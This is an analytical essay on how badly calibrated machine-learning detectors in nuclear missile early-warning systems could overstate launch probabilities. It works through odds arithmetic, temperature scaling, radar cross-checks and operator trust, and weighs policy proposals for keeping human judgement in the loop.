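Analysts can combine evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose half of a detector's training events were launches. An output of 95% then means the signal favours a launch by 19 to 1. If only 60% is justified under the new sensor condition, the correct figure is 1.5 to 1, so the detector has overstated the odds by a factor of about 13.

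Suppose a second new satellite has a detector with the same fault, and both report 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Software that treats the two reports as independent multiplies these odds and gets 361 to 1. If the signals are independent, the correct odds are $1.5\times1.5=2.25$ to 1, so the software has overstated them about 160 times. If both satellites are detecting the same reflection in the same way, the correct odds are still 1.5 to 1, and the overstatement is about 240 times.

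The table shows the result if analysts in a crisis had put the odds against a launch at 10 to 1 before either satellite reported.

| Evidence | Launch probability from the detectors' figures | Correct launch probability |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite | 66% | 13% |
| Two satellites with independent signals | 97% | 18% |
| Two satellites with the same signal | 97% | 13% |

An output of 50% can also mislead, because it looks neutral. If only 10% of the training events were launches, the detector's neutral output is 10%. An output of 50% then means that the signal raised the odds of a launch from 1:9 to 1:1, so software that combines evidence correctly will count it as 9:1 evidence for a launch. Starting from odds of 1:10, one such output raises the launch probability from 9% to 47%, and two independent ones raise it to 89%.

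This matters because temperature scaling and many Bayesian approximations pull uncertain predictions towards 50%. Engineers can avoid the problem by shrinking only the evidence. If $z$ is the detector's logit and $z_0$ is the logit of the launch share in training (−2.2 for 10%), the corrected logit is

$$z' = z_0+\frac{z-z_0}{T}$$

For a logit of 6 and a temperature of 15, ordinary temperature scaling gives 60%, which counts as evidence of about 13 to 1 for a launch. The formula above gives 16%, which counts as 1.7 to 1, and its output approaches the neutral 10% as $T$ grows.

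### Whether a warning assessment should use the probability

American warning crews state their confidence in words. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives an unofficial timeline for a Russian missile attack. In that timeline, an infrared satellite detects the plume about one minute after launch. By minute four, crews must report "no, medium or high" confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. If they report medium or high, officials notify the president.

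Neither Blair nor Hayes gives a probability for "medium" or "high". The 2011 instruction defines some categories numerically. For example, it rates a warning system's coverage green at 75% or more of the threat area and red below 25%. But it describes the warning itself in absolute terms and repeatedly requires it to be "unambiguous". The U.S. Space Force (2022) still used that language in a directive. Hayes calls the expectation of unambiguous warning often misleading, since real information is usually degraded. Yet according to the same instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

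A detector's probability would have to fit into this system. If "high" meant above 90%, the two faulty satellites in the table would produce a high-confidence report when the correct probability was 18% or less.

The main argument for using such probabilities is speed. In the request that Peck describes, the Pentagon says it would prefer results within two seconds and notes that existing tools have difficulty distinguishing objects that are close together. Hayes points out that recent wars have involved hundreds of missiles in a day. Operators would also have more time for each real event if software removed most of the false tracks, as Northrop Grumman's trial suggested it could.

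A number is also arguably easier to check than a word. Engineers can check how often a detector's 95% reports turn out to be right and correct the figure. They can do the same for "medium" confidence only if the crews record what they mean by it. Human judgement may be badly calibrated too, and rejecting the detector doesn't fix that.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) argues against relying on machine learning here. Missile launches are rare, so developers will use simulations based on intelligence about other countries' weapons, and that intelligence may be wrong. A detector trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Developers may also have too few real events to discover the error.

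The strength of these arguments depends on what the warning is for. For regional missile attacks, the 2011 instruction has a separate approach called "assured" warning, which allows more false reports so that warnings can go out faster. A false alarm there may only send troops to shelter, and frequent regional launches provide labels for calibration. The case for using a detector's probability is therefore much stronger than in a nuclear assessment, where the stakes are higher and there are no real attacks to learn from. But Hayes notes that the two warning systems share satellites and ground stations, so errors could spread from one to the other.

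A reasonable compromise for nuclear warning is to let the detector sort tracks and flag unusual ones, while analysts assess the evidence themselves. They should use its probability in the assessment only under sensor conditions where engineers have tested its calibration. The warning centre could use the same kind of colour code it uses for coverage to show whether the calibration has been tested under current conditions. It could also withdraw a faulty detector, since the instruction already requires regional crews to stop sending reports, if necessary, when a system fault keeps producing false ones.

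### Whether people or a second type of sensor would catch the error

Checking infrared satellites against radar, as the United States does, should stop a false infrared alarm from causing a launch, but not from causing a nuclear alert at the highest level. In Blair's timeline, radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, before the president gives an order at about minute 17, so defenders of automated warning can argue that a wrong probability won't cause a disaster. But by the time radar can expose a false alarm, the crews have reported their confidence and the president has been on the call for several minutes.

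A radar that detects nothing may also fail to correct the error completely. If the radar would detect 99% of real attacks, detecting nothing divides the odds of an attack by about 100. In the example with two independent satellites, this lowers the correct probability from 18% to 0.2%, but it lowers the probability calculated from the detectors' figures only from 97% to 27%. Analysts who trusted those figures might still fear that the radar had missed a real attack.

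The check is weaker if one program combines the infrared and radar data, or if both detectors learned from the same simulations, because the same error could affect both. Two infrared satellites offer some protection, because a reflection that is bright from one angle may be invisible from another, but they are not a substitute for radar.

In 1979, NORAD staff took three minutes to recognise a false warning caused by a test disk that someone had loaded into the live system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews in Blair's timeline have about as long between the first detection and their confidence report. The NORAD staff could also check other information, whereas Falcone and colleagues imagine an operator in 2028 whose new software no longer shows the raw sensor data. An operator who sees only "95%" has little basis for doubting it, however well designed the display is.

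Long experience with a detector can make this worse. The detector will be right almost every time it reports "no attack", because attacks almost never happen, but this is no evidence that its alarms are reliable. Falcone and colleagues warn that operators may come to trust it too much because of this record.

People can also dismiss real warnings. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes watch officers as inclined to look for harmless explanations, and suggests that an enemy could exploit this to disguise an attack. Operators who routinely discount an overconfident detector might discount it even when it is right.

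*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes using AI to strengthen human doubt, by training an algorithm on past false alarms and system failures to look for evidence that an alert is wrong. This would give operators a second opinion under pressure. However, the algorithm would have few serious false alarms to learn from, and their causes had little in common. After training on the false alarms caused by the moonrise and the test disk, it might not recognise one with a new cause. Its estimated probability that an alert is false would need calibration as much as the detector's output does, and that calibration would be just as hard to test.

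Falcone and colleagues would instead reduce the time pressure through a policy called "decide under attack", in which the president could order a delayed response and cancel it if the warning proved false. They argue that this would leave time for other sensors or the first impacts to confirm whether the attack was real. A president with that option would have less reason to act on an early probability from a new sensor, whether or not it was calibrated.
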